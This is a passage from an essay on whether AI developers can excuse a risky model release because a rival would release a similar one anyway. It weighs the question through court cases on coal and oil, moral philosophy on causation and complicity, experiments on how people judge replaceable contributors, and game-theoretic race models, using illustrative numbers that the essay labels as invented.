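Australia's environment minister had more success with the argument. Citing new evidence about climate change, an environmental group asked her to reconsider how the government was assessing extensions to two coal mines, Narrabri and Mount Pleasant. According to *"Living wonders" case fails as Federal Court dismisses climate change challenge*, by the law firm HopgoodGanim, she refused partly because she thought that without the extensions, buyers would probably get an equivalent amount of coal from another supplier. Environmental Justice Australia (2024), which represented the group, says this argument is known as the "drug-dealers defence".

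The trial judge held that the minister was free to consider what would happen without the mines. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Environment Council of Central Queensland v Minister for the Environment and Water* (2024), the appeal judges also ruled in her favour, but they did not endorse the substitution argument. They read her decision as assuming that the extensions went ahead and finding that the extensions would not be a "substantial cause" of damage to protected places. One reason for that finding was that Mount Pleasant's extension would produce emissions equal to only 0.042 per cent of the world's total in 2019. This reasoning is closer to the bandit's excuse about a single bean than to a claim that someone else would supply the coal.

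Mount Pleasant's expansion later failed on other grounds. Drugmand (2026), in *Australia’s High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds*, reports that the court found the approval was granted without adequate examination of emissions from burning the coal overseas. A hostile opinion column, MacroBusiness' *High Court's coal emissions ruling defies common sense* (2026), quotes the court's finding that the state regulator also had to consider conditions to minimise those emissions. A regulator considering such conditions may still need to estimate how much coal other mines would supply.

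The clearest acceptance of the substitution argument came from the Netherlands. Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, had won an order requiring Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent between 2019 and 2030, including those from customers who burn its fuels. Shell appealed, saying that about two-thirds of its customers' emissions came from oil and gas that other companies had produced and Shell only resold. It argued that it could comply by reselling less, but other traders would then take over the business. Its expert gave the example of Enron, a large energy trader whose bankruptcy in 2001 affected the spot market for oil for only a few months.

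In *Shell plc v Milieudefensie* (2024), the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order, mainly because climate science did not provide a specific percentage to impose on Shell. The court also accepted the argument about resale, because the campaigners had not shown that lower sales by Shell would reduce emissions.

The same judges thought that other companies would find it harder to make up for a limit on production than for a limit on resale. The campaigners' experts had cited research on what would happen if the United States stopped issuing licences to extract fossil fuels. According to that research, world consumption would fall by 20 to 60 per cent of the cut in American production, which means a replacement share of 40 to 80 per cent. The judges replied that the research covered a whole country's production and could not show what would happen if one company sold less.

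AI has both producers and resellers. If a reseller stops hosting someone else's open-weight model, its customers can switch to another host within days. A developer that has trained a model nobody else can match is more like a producer, and others will take longer to replace what it withholds.

The rulings also differed because the burden of proof fell on different parties. The American bureau had to support its own analysis, and the Australian mining company had to justify the mine it wanted to build. In the Netherlands, the campaigners had to show that a court order would do some good. So the courts could reach opposite results without disagreeing about how markets work. A developer planning a release is in a similar position to the mining company. It wants to do something risky and knows more about its model than anyone else, so it should have to produce the evidence.

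### A formula for the harm a release adds

For an AI model, the main quantity to estimate is how many extra months people will have the capability because of the release. Suppose a developer looks T months ahead. With probability p, a rival would release a comparable model after a lag of L months, so the developer's release brings the capability forward by L months. With probability 1 − p, nobody else would release one during the whole period, so the release adds all T months. On average it adds:

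added months = pL + (1 − p)T

Multiplying this by the harm per month gives the harm from the model itself. Two more effects need to go in. Race acceleration brings forward the harm from the next generation of models. The release may also prevent some harm if the developer's model is safer than the rival's and some users choose it once both are available. The full formula is:

net added harm = h[pL + (1 − p)T] + Ag − p(T − L)d

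The values below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Months the developer looks ahead | 24 |
| p | Probability that a rival would release a comparable model | 0.9 |
| L | Replacement lag, in months | 4 |
| h | Harm per month from the capability | 10 |
| A | Race acceleration, in months | 2 |
| g | Net harm per month from the next generation of models | 40 |
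| d | Harm avoided per month because some users choose the safer version | 1 |

A rival has a 90 per cent chance of releasing a similar model within four months, so the release adds an expected 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 24 = 6 months. At 10 units of harm a month, the model itself adds 60 units, and race acceleration adds 80. The safer version prevents 0.9 × 20 × 1 = 18 units, so the total is 60 + 80 − 18 = 122 units. With no rival, the release would add 24 months and 240 units. The rival's existence only roughly halves the harm, although most people would say that such a high chance of a similar release made the outcome inevitable.

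Of the six added months, 2.4 come from the 10 per cent chance that nobody else would release the model. A developer that rounded 90 per cent up to certainty would estimate four months instead of six. The error grows with the length of the period. Over five years, the release adds 9.6 months on average, and six of them come from that 10 per cent chance.

The probability also has to refer to the kind of release the developer is considering. If the rival is 90 per cent likely to sell access to its model but only 30 per cent likely to publish the weights, a developer deciding whether to publish its own weights should use 0.3. This gives 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 24 = 18 added months of open access, three times the original estimate.

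The formula treats every month as equally dangerous, so it leaves out some of the harm from releasing early. If defenders would use the four months for repairs, as in the earlier hospital example, releasing now would cause more than four months' worth of harm. The inputs are also uncertain. Comparing models can give a range for L, but A is much harder to observe.

### Benefits are as replaceable as harms

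Suppose the model also does 15 units of good a month, by helping doctors and programmers, for example. If a rival's model would have reached the attackers anyway, it would have reached the doctors and programmers too, so the release adds only six months of this benefit, or 90 units. That is less than the 122 units of harm, even though the model does 360 units of good over two years.

The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, in one of its rulings, summarised a 2017 American case about expanding a coal mine in Montana. Officials had counted the mine's economic benefits but treated its emissions as having no effect, reasoning that power stations would otherwise burn other coal. The judge called this illogical because it inflated the mine's benefits while playing down the damage. If other mines would have produced the coal, they would have paid wages and taxes too.

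The next table applies the same discount to benefits and harms. Each row changes only the values it mentions.

| Case | Added months | Net added harm | Added benefit | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival and no race | 24 | 240 | 360 | +120 |
| The original example | 6 | 122 | 90 | −32 |
| No race acceleration (A = 0) | 6 | 42 | 90 | +48 |
| Rival certain to release (p = 1) | 4 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
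| No race acceleration, and harm of 20 a month | 6 | 102 | 90 | −12 |

Without race acceleration, the release instead does more good than harm. The good and harm balance if the release brings rivals' next models forward by 1.2 months, or about five weeks. The developer would need to know whether the actual acceleration would be more or less than that, and it is unlikely to know this with any confidence.

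A rival can also weaken the case for a release. The model does more good than harm in the first row, where there is no rival. In the original example, the rival would have supplied most of that good anyway, and the rest is too small to outweigh the harm from a faster race. If the rival is certain to release, the balance is even lower.

Developers usually need the inevitability argument for models that do more harm than good, as in the last row. Without a rival, releasing that model would do 120 units of net harm over two years. With the rival, the release still does 12 units of net harm, because replacement shrinks the benefits along with the harms. To claim that the release makes things better, the developer would have to show that its own version is safer and that enough people would choose it over the rival's. The last row already includes 18 units for this, which is too few to offset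 the remaining harm.

Some benefits, such as Sophie's donations, are harder to replace than others. A developer could say the same of profits it spends on safety research, if its rival would have spent them on something else. Some groups may also wait longer than others for a substitute. At the illustrative rates in Commey's model, a release would give attackers the capability about 10.7 months earlier on average over a two-year period, and ordinary defenders about 12.9 months earlier. The developer should multiply the harm by the first figure and the benefit to defenders by the second.

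## The view that doing it is wrong even if someone else would

Suppose replacement is certain and complete. If the developer of the hospital model holds it back, a rival will publish an equally capable one on the same day, and the same attackers will break into the same hospitals. The first three premises of the inevitability argument are then true. Anyone who still thinks the release is wrong has to reject premise 4, the principle that an act cannot be wrong because of a harm it makes no difference to. Philosophers and lawyers have several reasons for rejecting this principle, some of which apply better to a weapons laboratory than to an AI company.

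### George's own commitments

Williams thinks George should turn down the weapons job even though refusing wouldn't spare anyone. He argues in *Utilitarianism For and Against* that people seldom pursue happiness itself, and that what makes them happy is caring about a person, a cause, an institution or a career. Some of these matter so much that they shape a whole life. Williams calls them commitments, and one of his examples is working for the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A utilitarian has to count George's commitment as one satisfaction among many, so George has to drop it if taking the job would produce more satisfaction overall.

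Taking the job produces the better total because of what the other chemist wants to do. If that chemist had scruples too, George could refuse with a clear conscience. George would therefore have to give up something he has built his life around because somebody else has a bad project. Williams finds this demand absurd. He says it separates George from his own actions and so is, in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity.

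He also denies that people who refuse bring about what others then do. If Jim won't shoot one captive and the captain has all twenty killed, the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative. Jim's refusal gives the captain an opportunity, but doesn't make him take it. By the same reasoning, a developer that holds back a model does not make its rival publish one.

Williams thought the utilitarian was wrong about George but probably right about Jim, whose case he called "different, and harder". But he denied that Jim could find the answer just by comparing the numbers of deaths. Jim would also have to ask how far his objection to killing people is really an objection to their being killed, and how much it matters that these people are standing in front of him.

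The integrity objection depends on whatever commitments a person happens to have, which limits its use against a release. It gives George a reason to refuse, but not the chemist without scruples. A researcher whose deepest project is building powerful AI could even appeal to integrity as a reason to carry on. The objection can explain why Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who resigned from the wartime atomic bomb project, might have been right to leave even if his departure changed nothing, but it cannot show that the colleagues who stayed did wrong. It also concerns people, and while a company's employees have lives shaped by their commitments, it is doubtful whether the company itself does.

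### Two fatal shots

Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If only one of them had fired, he would still have died. Premise 4 therefore implies that his death does not make either shot wrong, even though X and Y murdered him. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that the outcome has more than one sufficient cause.

Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, traced the problem to a mistake about which effects matter. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, describes this mistake as the belief that when we judge an act by its results, we need to consider only that act's own effects. Parfit held that an act can also be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. For example, X and Y together killed the man, who would have lived if neither had fired. To exclude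 bystanders, Parfit defined the group that does the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently.

Parfit's principle is harder to apply when a rival would act but has not yet done so. Suppose Y is waiting with a gun and will shoot a man only if X doesn't. X fires, the man dies, and Y puts his gun away. Once again X made no difference, but this time his shot is not part of a set of harmful acts, because Y hasn't shot anybody, and acting differently would have meant firing. Read literally, the principle does not imply that X acted wrongly, or that a developer does so when its release leads a rival to shelve a similar model.

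We could extend the principle to cover plans as well as acts, so that the set contains X's shot and Y's intention to shoot if X didn't. The man would have lived if both had been different. But the wrongness of X's shot would then depend on what Y was planning, which is strange, because most people would condemn X without knowing that Y was there.

Parfit's principle does cover the more common case in which the rival goes ahead anyway. If the developer publishes in January and the rival in July, attackers can use either model after July, and the two releases together cause the harm that follows. Even without the principle, the developer is at fault for harm in the first six months, when its release made a difference by itself.

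Parfit later gave the principle up. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unfinished draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now separated what would be right if we knew all the facts from what we ought to do on the evidence we have, which is what matters for blame. Judged by the facts, X and Y together acted wrongly but neither did so individually, since neither made the man's life any shorter. Whether they are to blame depends on what they believed and why they fired:

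- If neither knew about the other, each tried to commit murder and is as guilty as a successful murderer.
- If they agreed to shoot, each acted wrongly in making the agreement, because it made the other man's shot more likely.
- If each was certain that the other would fire, without any agreement, neither intended to shorten the man's life, and the blame depends on their motives.

A developer that appeals to inevitability claims to be in the last position. Parfit gives no general verdict on it. He says that if there is any chance that enough others will hold back, and holding back does no harm, even a consequentialist should hold back, because it might help. But he adds that any downside to holding back changes the case, and for a developer there is nearly always one. *Overdetermination and Obligation*, a book chapter, also rejects Parfit's 1984 view and suggests that people's intentions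 decide whether such acts are wrong. That works well for murderers, who intend the harm, but few AI developers intend harms such as a break-in at a hospital.

Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, offer a principle that deals better with a rival who is waiting to act. They imagine 51 people who each shovel a load of garden waste into a lake until the water covers a small island and drowns a man. Forty loads would have been enough. They suggest that the strength of each person's reason not to shovel depends on how bad the outcome is and how likely that person's waste is to actually help cause it. If the 51 take turns in a random order, each has a 40 in 51 chance, or about 78 per cent, of being among the first 40, whose waste floods the island.

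This probability is no lower when a rival is waiting to publish. If the developer publishes first and attackers use its model, its release will almost certainly help cause the break-ins, whereas the probability is zero if the developer holds back.

Sceptics will ask why it matters whose waste killed Robinson, since he drowns in any case. Barry and Øverland point to an awkward consequence of the sceptics' view, though they don't claim to refute it. Suppose somebody could still rescue Robinson by imposing a burden on the people with shovels. It seems fair to impose a larger burden on them than on a bystander, which is hard to explain if none of them had any reason to stop. Similarly, hospitals that need money for repairs seem to have a stronger claim on the company that published the model than on one that would otherwise have published it.

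### What courts count as a cause

Judges have had to deal with overdetermination too. They normally decide whether a defendant caused an injury by asking whether it would have happened but for what the defendant did. Robertson (2009) cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi on the "virtual universality" of this but-for test. The test fails when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. Whoever lit either fire can say that the other would have done the same damage, so under the test neither person caused the house to burn down.

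Courts have generally rejected that result. Many American courts instead ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, complains that they use this phrase far too widely, and quotes another scholar who calls it "not so much a test as an incantation".

Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, popularised a more exact alternative, now called the NESS test. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the result. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* notes that H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had already developed a largely identical test. In the example of the two fires, the first fire, the dry timber and the wind are together enough to burn down the house without the second fire, but the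 timber and wind alone are not. The first fire is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning shows that the second is too. According to Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, most scholars by then thought Wright's version improved on Hart and Honoré's.

Because the conditions must be actual, a merely possible replacement is not a cause. The developer's release, the attackers' downloads and the unrepaired software all existed. Together they were enough for the break-ins, and without the release, the other two would not have been. A similar set for the rival's model would have to include its publication, which never happened. Neyers (2004), in *Loss of a Chance et al*, an email to a lawyers' discussion list, gives the example of somebody who takes poison and is shot dead before it can work. The NESS test, as Wright explains it, does not count the poisoner as a cause of death,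 even though the poisoner, unlike the rival, did more than plan.

Barry and Øverland think the test still counts too many acts as causes. If Bill and Ben each throw a rock at a window, and Ben's passes through the hole that Bill's has just made, Ben's throw seems to be a necessary element of a sufficient set, yet he plainly didn't help to break the window. Wright's defenders can answer that Bill's rock pre-empted Ben's, but then they have to know which rock did the damage before applying the test. This dispute doesn't help the developer, who is in Bill's position because the developer's model is the one that did the damage.

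Causing harm does not by itself make someone liable. For example, a court may have to decide whether the attackers' own choices relieve the developer of responsibility. Barry and Øverland also mention legal rules that favour defendants when the harm would have happened anyway, including one that limits damages. So a court could find that a release caused a break-in and still consider, when setting damages, that a rival would have made a similar release.

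Moral blame also depends on more than causation. Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Torpe Touborg argue in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023) that people are to blame for a bad outcome when they cared too little about that kind of outcome and their lack of care caused it. They imagine Suzy, who breaks an elderly couple's window to upset them. The shock gives the husband a fatal heart attack. If Suzy cared about his life as she should have, she is to blame for the broken window but not for his death. On this account, a developer that warned the hospitals and gave them time to make repairs may not be to blame for a later break-in, but a developer that never looked into the danger, because a rival was going to publish anyway, probably would be.

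### Taking part in someone else's wrong

X and Y fire the bullets themselves, but an AI developer usually supplies something that other people misuse. The question is then whether the developer is complicit, meaning morally responsible for taking part in a wrong even if its part didn't change the outcome.

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, however little difference they make. One of his main examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many bombers took part that one fewer would have changed very little, but each crew meant to contribute to the raid. On this account, George would be wrong to join a laboratory whose purpose is to make weapons. It is less clear that a developer would be wrong to publish a general-purpose model and hope nobody will attack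 a hospital with it, because the developer does not intend to take part in any attack.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that people can be complicit in a wrong without a shared intention, as long as they contribute to it and know, or should know, that they are doing so. Aid workers who bring food to a refugee camp can be complicit if militias control the camp and live off the food, even if the workers hate what the militias do. Lepora and Goodin say complicity comes in degrees and is sometimes justified overall. The table applies the main factors they consider to an AI release, with invented examples.

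| Factor | More complicity | Less complicity |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | Attackers shut down intensive care units | Attackers deface a hospital's website |
| Knowledge | The developer's own tests revealed the danger | Nobody could have foreseen the misuse |
| Choice | The developer released the model to win customers | A government forced it to |
| Size of the contribution | The attack depends on the model | The model saves attackers a few minutes |
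| Reversibility | The developer published the weights | It can cut off the attackers' access |
| Shared purpose | The developer wants the attack to succeed | It helps hospitals to defend themselves |

A rival's willingness to release a similar system mainly affects how much the developer contributes to any wrongdoing, since a wrongdoer who could easily get the same help elsewhere depends less on any one helper. The developer still knows just as much and is just as free to choose. So on this view, being replaceable can make the developer less complicit, but is unlikely to remove complicity entirely.

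Talbot (2017), in *Replaceable Lawyers and Guilty Defendants*, goes further and argues that being replaceable can count against taking part. Many criminal lawyers can expect that if they turn down a client, someone equally capable will take the case. Talbot concludes that it is wrong for these lawyers to defend people who deserve punishment. He grants that defendants have a right to a defence which outweighs any rights it might infringe, and that the benefits of defending them are greater than the harm. But he thinks the expectation of being replaced makes the reasons for defending the client extremely weak, while weakening the reasons against much less.

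For someone who counts only the difference a developer makes, the fact that someone else would release a similar model reduces both the harms and the benefits of its release. Under Talbot's asymmetry, that fact would weaken the justification from benefits but not the objection to harms, so the inevitability argument would backfire. If a rival is about to give doctors an equally good model, the developer can hardly justify its own release by the benefit to doctors, but it would still be helping the attackers.

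A lawyer might challenge the asymmetry, though, by saying that standing by a client is a personal duty, which matters as much as the personal reason not to help a guilty person escape punishment. If one of these reasons still holds when another lawyer would take the case, the other may too. The argument also doesn't apply to a lawyer who has good reason to think nobody else will take the case.

### How people judge replaceable contributors

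People tend to hold someone less responsible if others could have taken their place. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, tested this with an imaginary village where every ship needs a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. Participants saw which three people had helped build a ship and how many others in the village had the same trades, then rated each helper's responsibility for the ship from 0 to 100. All three helpers were equally necessary, and the ship always got built. Other participants judged gears in a machine instead of craftspeople.

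Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that ratings would fall as it became more likely that somebody else would have stepped in. They calculated that probability as:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the chance that one of the n possible replacements would have been available. If there are three possible replacements and each is 75 per cent likely to be available, replaceability is 98 per cent. If each is 25 per cent likely to be available, it is 58 per cent.

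They ran three experiments with 100 people each. Half the people judged craftspeople and the other half judged gears. In the first experiment, each helper had between zero and three possible replacements. Ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the first replacement produced the largest drop. The fitted model implies a rating of about 88 for a craftsperson nobody could replace and about 60 for one whom somebody would certainly have replaced.

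The second experiment also varied how busy the replacements were. Craftspeople with four busy replacements got an average rating of 69.5, compared with 63.3 for those whose four replacements had time to spare. In the third experiment, participants also learned how busy the helpers had been. Replaceability lowered the ratings again, but the helper's own availability had no clear effect on judgements of people.

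Some people did not care whether a helper could be replaced. In the first experiment, 18 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople gave answers that better fit a model in which all helpers are equally responsible. One of them explained that the ship needed all three trades, no matter how many people were available.

The experiments covered only good outcomes. Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to follow the same pattern, and cite earlier research in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. In their *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’*, they acknowledge that they did not randomly assign participants to judge people or gears. This weakens comparisons between the two groups but not the main result, because each participant rated helpers with different numbers of replacements.

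By these ratings, a developer would have only a partial excuse, since even a helper certain to be replaced kept about two-thirds of the responsibility. A leading developer might have less of an excuse. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, found that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence what others do, especially those who know they have that influence.

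The experiments describe how people judge but do not show that they judge correctly. A consequentialist could say that the participants gave too little weight to whether someone else would have done it, and Kutz could say that they gave it too much.

### The cost of clean hands

Consequentialists can object to these arguments as Glover objected to Solzhenitsyn's principle, by saying that other people may suffer because we keep our hands clean. If Jim refuses to shoot, nineteen people die, and their relatives can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented it. Similarly, a careful developer that leaves the field to a reckless one may keep its hands clean but let the reckless one harm people. Utilitarians sometimes call such refusals self-indulgent squeamishness.

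Williams replied that the charge of squeamishness assumes what it needs to prove. If Jim's revulsion were merely an unpleasant feeling, it would count for almost nothing against nineteen lives. But Jim feels it because he thinks shooting a captive would be wrong. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that he is mistaken, and can only prompt him to ask whether he really believes that.

That reply shows that Jim's scruples should be taken seriously, though Williams himself thought Jim should probably accept the offer. The developer's critics have a better answer: Jim's case is not like a release with a perfect replacement. The captives are begging Jim to accept because his choice will save nearly all of them. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model on the same terms, the developer loses revenue and perhaps influence by holding back, but nobody outside the company is worse off.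 To argue that holding back would lead to deaths, the developer has to rely on the safer-hands argument.

Sometimes that argument will be sound, and then the conflict is real. A person can believe that contributing to harm is seriously wrong and still think that preventing a much greater harm justifies it. But Barry and Øverland point out that on the ordinary view, people who justifiably harm an innocent person usually still owe that person compensation. If the same holds for those who knowingly supply the means, a developer that was right to release its model could still owe something to the hospitals that attackers used it to break into, even if the rival's model would have enabled just as many break-ins.

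## The view that the argument fails when many parties use it

Suppose five developers each have a model that finds flaws in hospital software. All five would prefer that nobody publish such a model, but each expects the other four to publish, so they all do. When attackers start breaking into hospital systems, each developer can truthfully say that holding back alone would not have made the hospitals any safer. Each developer's prediction was correct, but only because the others made the same prediction and acted on it. If each had expected the others to hold back, that prediction would also have been correct, because none of them would have published.

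This objection concerns premise 2, that someone else will release a comparable model. A single developer can take its rivals' releases as given, but the five developers together choose whether those releases happen.

### A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt

Whether the five developers could have expected restraint depends on what each stands to gain. The tables below show one developer's payoff, in arbitrary units, for each combination of its own choice and the choice of the other four. The first shows a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by releasing, but all end up worse off because they all release.

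| One developer | The other four hold back | The other four release |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Releases | 12 | 1 |

Each developer does better by releasing, whether the others hold back (12 instead of 10) or release (1 instead of 0). All five therefore release and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each if all had held back. A developer that predicts its rivals will release is right, whatever the rivals believe about one another. But the prediction is not its real reason for releasing, because it would have released even if it had been sure the others would hold back.

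The second table differs only in the payoff for releasing alone, which drops from 12 to 2. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but who each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave.

| One developer | The other four hold back | The other four release |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Releases | 2 | 1 |

In this case, a developer does best by doing what the others do, whether that is releasing or holding back. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what developers expect of each other. The inevitability argument is then a self-fulfilling prediction. Even a long record of correct forecasts would not show that the releases were inevitable, because forecasts of restraint would also have come true.

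In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the numbers in the second table for two states deciding whether to race to superintelligence. They argue that such a race could lead to war, loss of control over the AI or the end of democracy in the winning country, so a state that trusted its rival to hold back would not want to race. The state doesn't need to be certain that its rival will hold back. If q is the chance that it will, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so the state should hold back whenever q is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent.

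Trust is harder with more parties. If a single release would spoil the result for everyone, one of our five developers needs an 11 per cent chance that the other four will all hold back. If they decide independently, each must be about 58 per cent likely to hold back (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.11).

Many people assume that AI developers are in the first game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls their position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find that the same assumption is central to the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). They reject the assumption, partly because they think racing makes opponents more likely to race.

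### How the same risks can produce either game

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the example of a country that thinks the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Building superintelligence first lowers the risk if the rival is rushing, but rushing raises it by 40 percentage points if the rival is not.

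Whether this is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the country feels about its rival. Suppose it values a future that it leads at 100, one that its rival leads at 50, a shared future at 75 and extinction at 0. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 and rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so this is a stag hunt. Now suppose the country values a future led by its rival at 0 and a shared future at 50. If the rival holds back, holding back is worth only 0.9 × 50 = 45 and rushing is still worth 50, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the chances of extinction are the same.

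Companies may be in neither game. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. If that risk is low, both firms prefer racing to keeping pace with safety research, so neither would want an agreement to slow down. The public might still want one, because the firms in the model consider only what a disaster would do to their profits.

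At moderate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms that start level are each worth 0.40 if both keep pace with safety research and 0.345 if both race. But if its rival never slows down, a leader that slows until the rival catches up gets only 0.340, so it does slightly better to race. At high levels of risk, a leader whose rival always races would still gain by slowing down for a while, so it could not defend racing even as self-interest.

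### More teams and fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an older and simpler model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI works and a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

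A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, so this cost is the same tiny amount divided by n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

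se / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, safety is 2/5 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team discounts the harm from its own carelessness by the chance that another team will win. All the teams are using something close to the inevitability argument at the same time.

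The next table gives the chance of disaster under the model's formulas, again with a maximum capability of 2.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge raises the overall risk here, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk. Extra teams usually raise it too, but they can lower it if capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. In that case, with a maximum capability of 10 and full enmity, the overall risk is about 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

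Armstrong and colleagues' result about knowledge seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms have more trouble keeping to a safe pace when they can hide their latest models. But Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other continually, and each can threaten to race if it sees the other racing. Knowing how strong a rival is may therefore increase the danger, while knowing whether it is keeping an agreement reduces it. Neither model estimates the real risk, and Armstrong and colleagues' model assumes that only the first AI matters, which is not true of most releases.

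### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can also release too much without being selfish or hostile. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. Each person estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought about two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

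Suppose that releasing a certain model would be harmful, and that each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. Each has a 90 per cent chance of getting it right, so the chance that all five do is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59 per cent. That leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them releases the model. In general, if each of N developers has a chance p of making the mistake:

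chance of a release = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With ten developers, the chance of a release is 65 per cent. Commercial interest would also raise the chance, because a developer that stands to profit is more likely to judge its own model safe. If each of five developers has a 20 per cent chance of error, the chance of a release is 67 per cent. Shared errors lower the chance. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release stays at 10 per cent.

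If a developer has correctly judged the model to be dangerous, the chance that at least one of the other four gets it wrong is 34 per cent, so release is far from inevitable. But if each developer that sees the danger reasons that somebody is bound to release the model anyway, all five will release it, and the chance of harm will rise from 41 per cent to 100 per cent.

### Remedies for the curse and their critics

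Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe several ways to follow it.

The most obvious remedy is for the parties to share their evidence and talk to each other. But they may not know who the others are, the evidence may be dangerous to share, and well-informed people still disagree. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might also prevent AI companies from coordinating a pause.

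People who can't talk to each other can still correct their own estimates. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth, because the winner is usually whoever overvalued it most. Similarly, a developer can ask what it would believe about the release if it knew that it was the most optimistic of the five. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be when the true value and the errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone should go ahead if their estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two people and to 1 for each of four. They admit that few people could do this calculation in practice, because the value of a decision is rarely a single number.

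The parties could also keep their own opinions but let the group decide, either through existing laws and institutions or by a vote. In the example, a majority vote would go wrong only if at least three of the five developers made the same mistake, and the chance of that is under 1 per cent. If voting is impossible, each party can try to imagine how the vote would go.

It is less clear who should vote. A vote among developers with a model to release leaves out the hospitals, as well as the most cautious developers, which thought such models too dangerous to build. Giving every party a veto would create the opposite problem, because a single mistaken party could block a beneficial release. If each developer had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking such a release harmful, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one blocked it. National laws can recreate the original problem among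 countries, since the most permissive one then decides.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to the principle itself, which is that much of what we now regard as progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote might include outsiders, who might have sided with Ellsberg. They also suggest that people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

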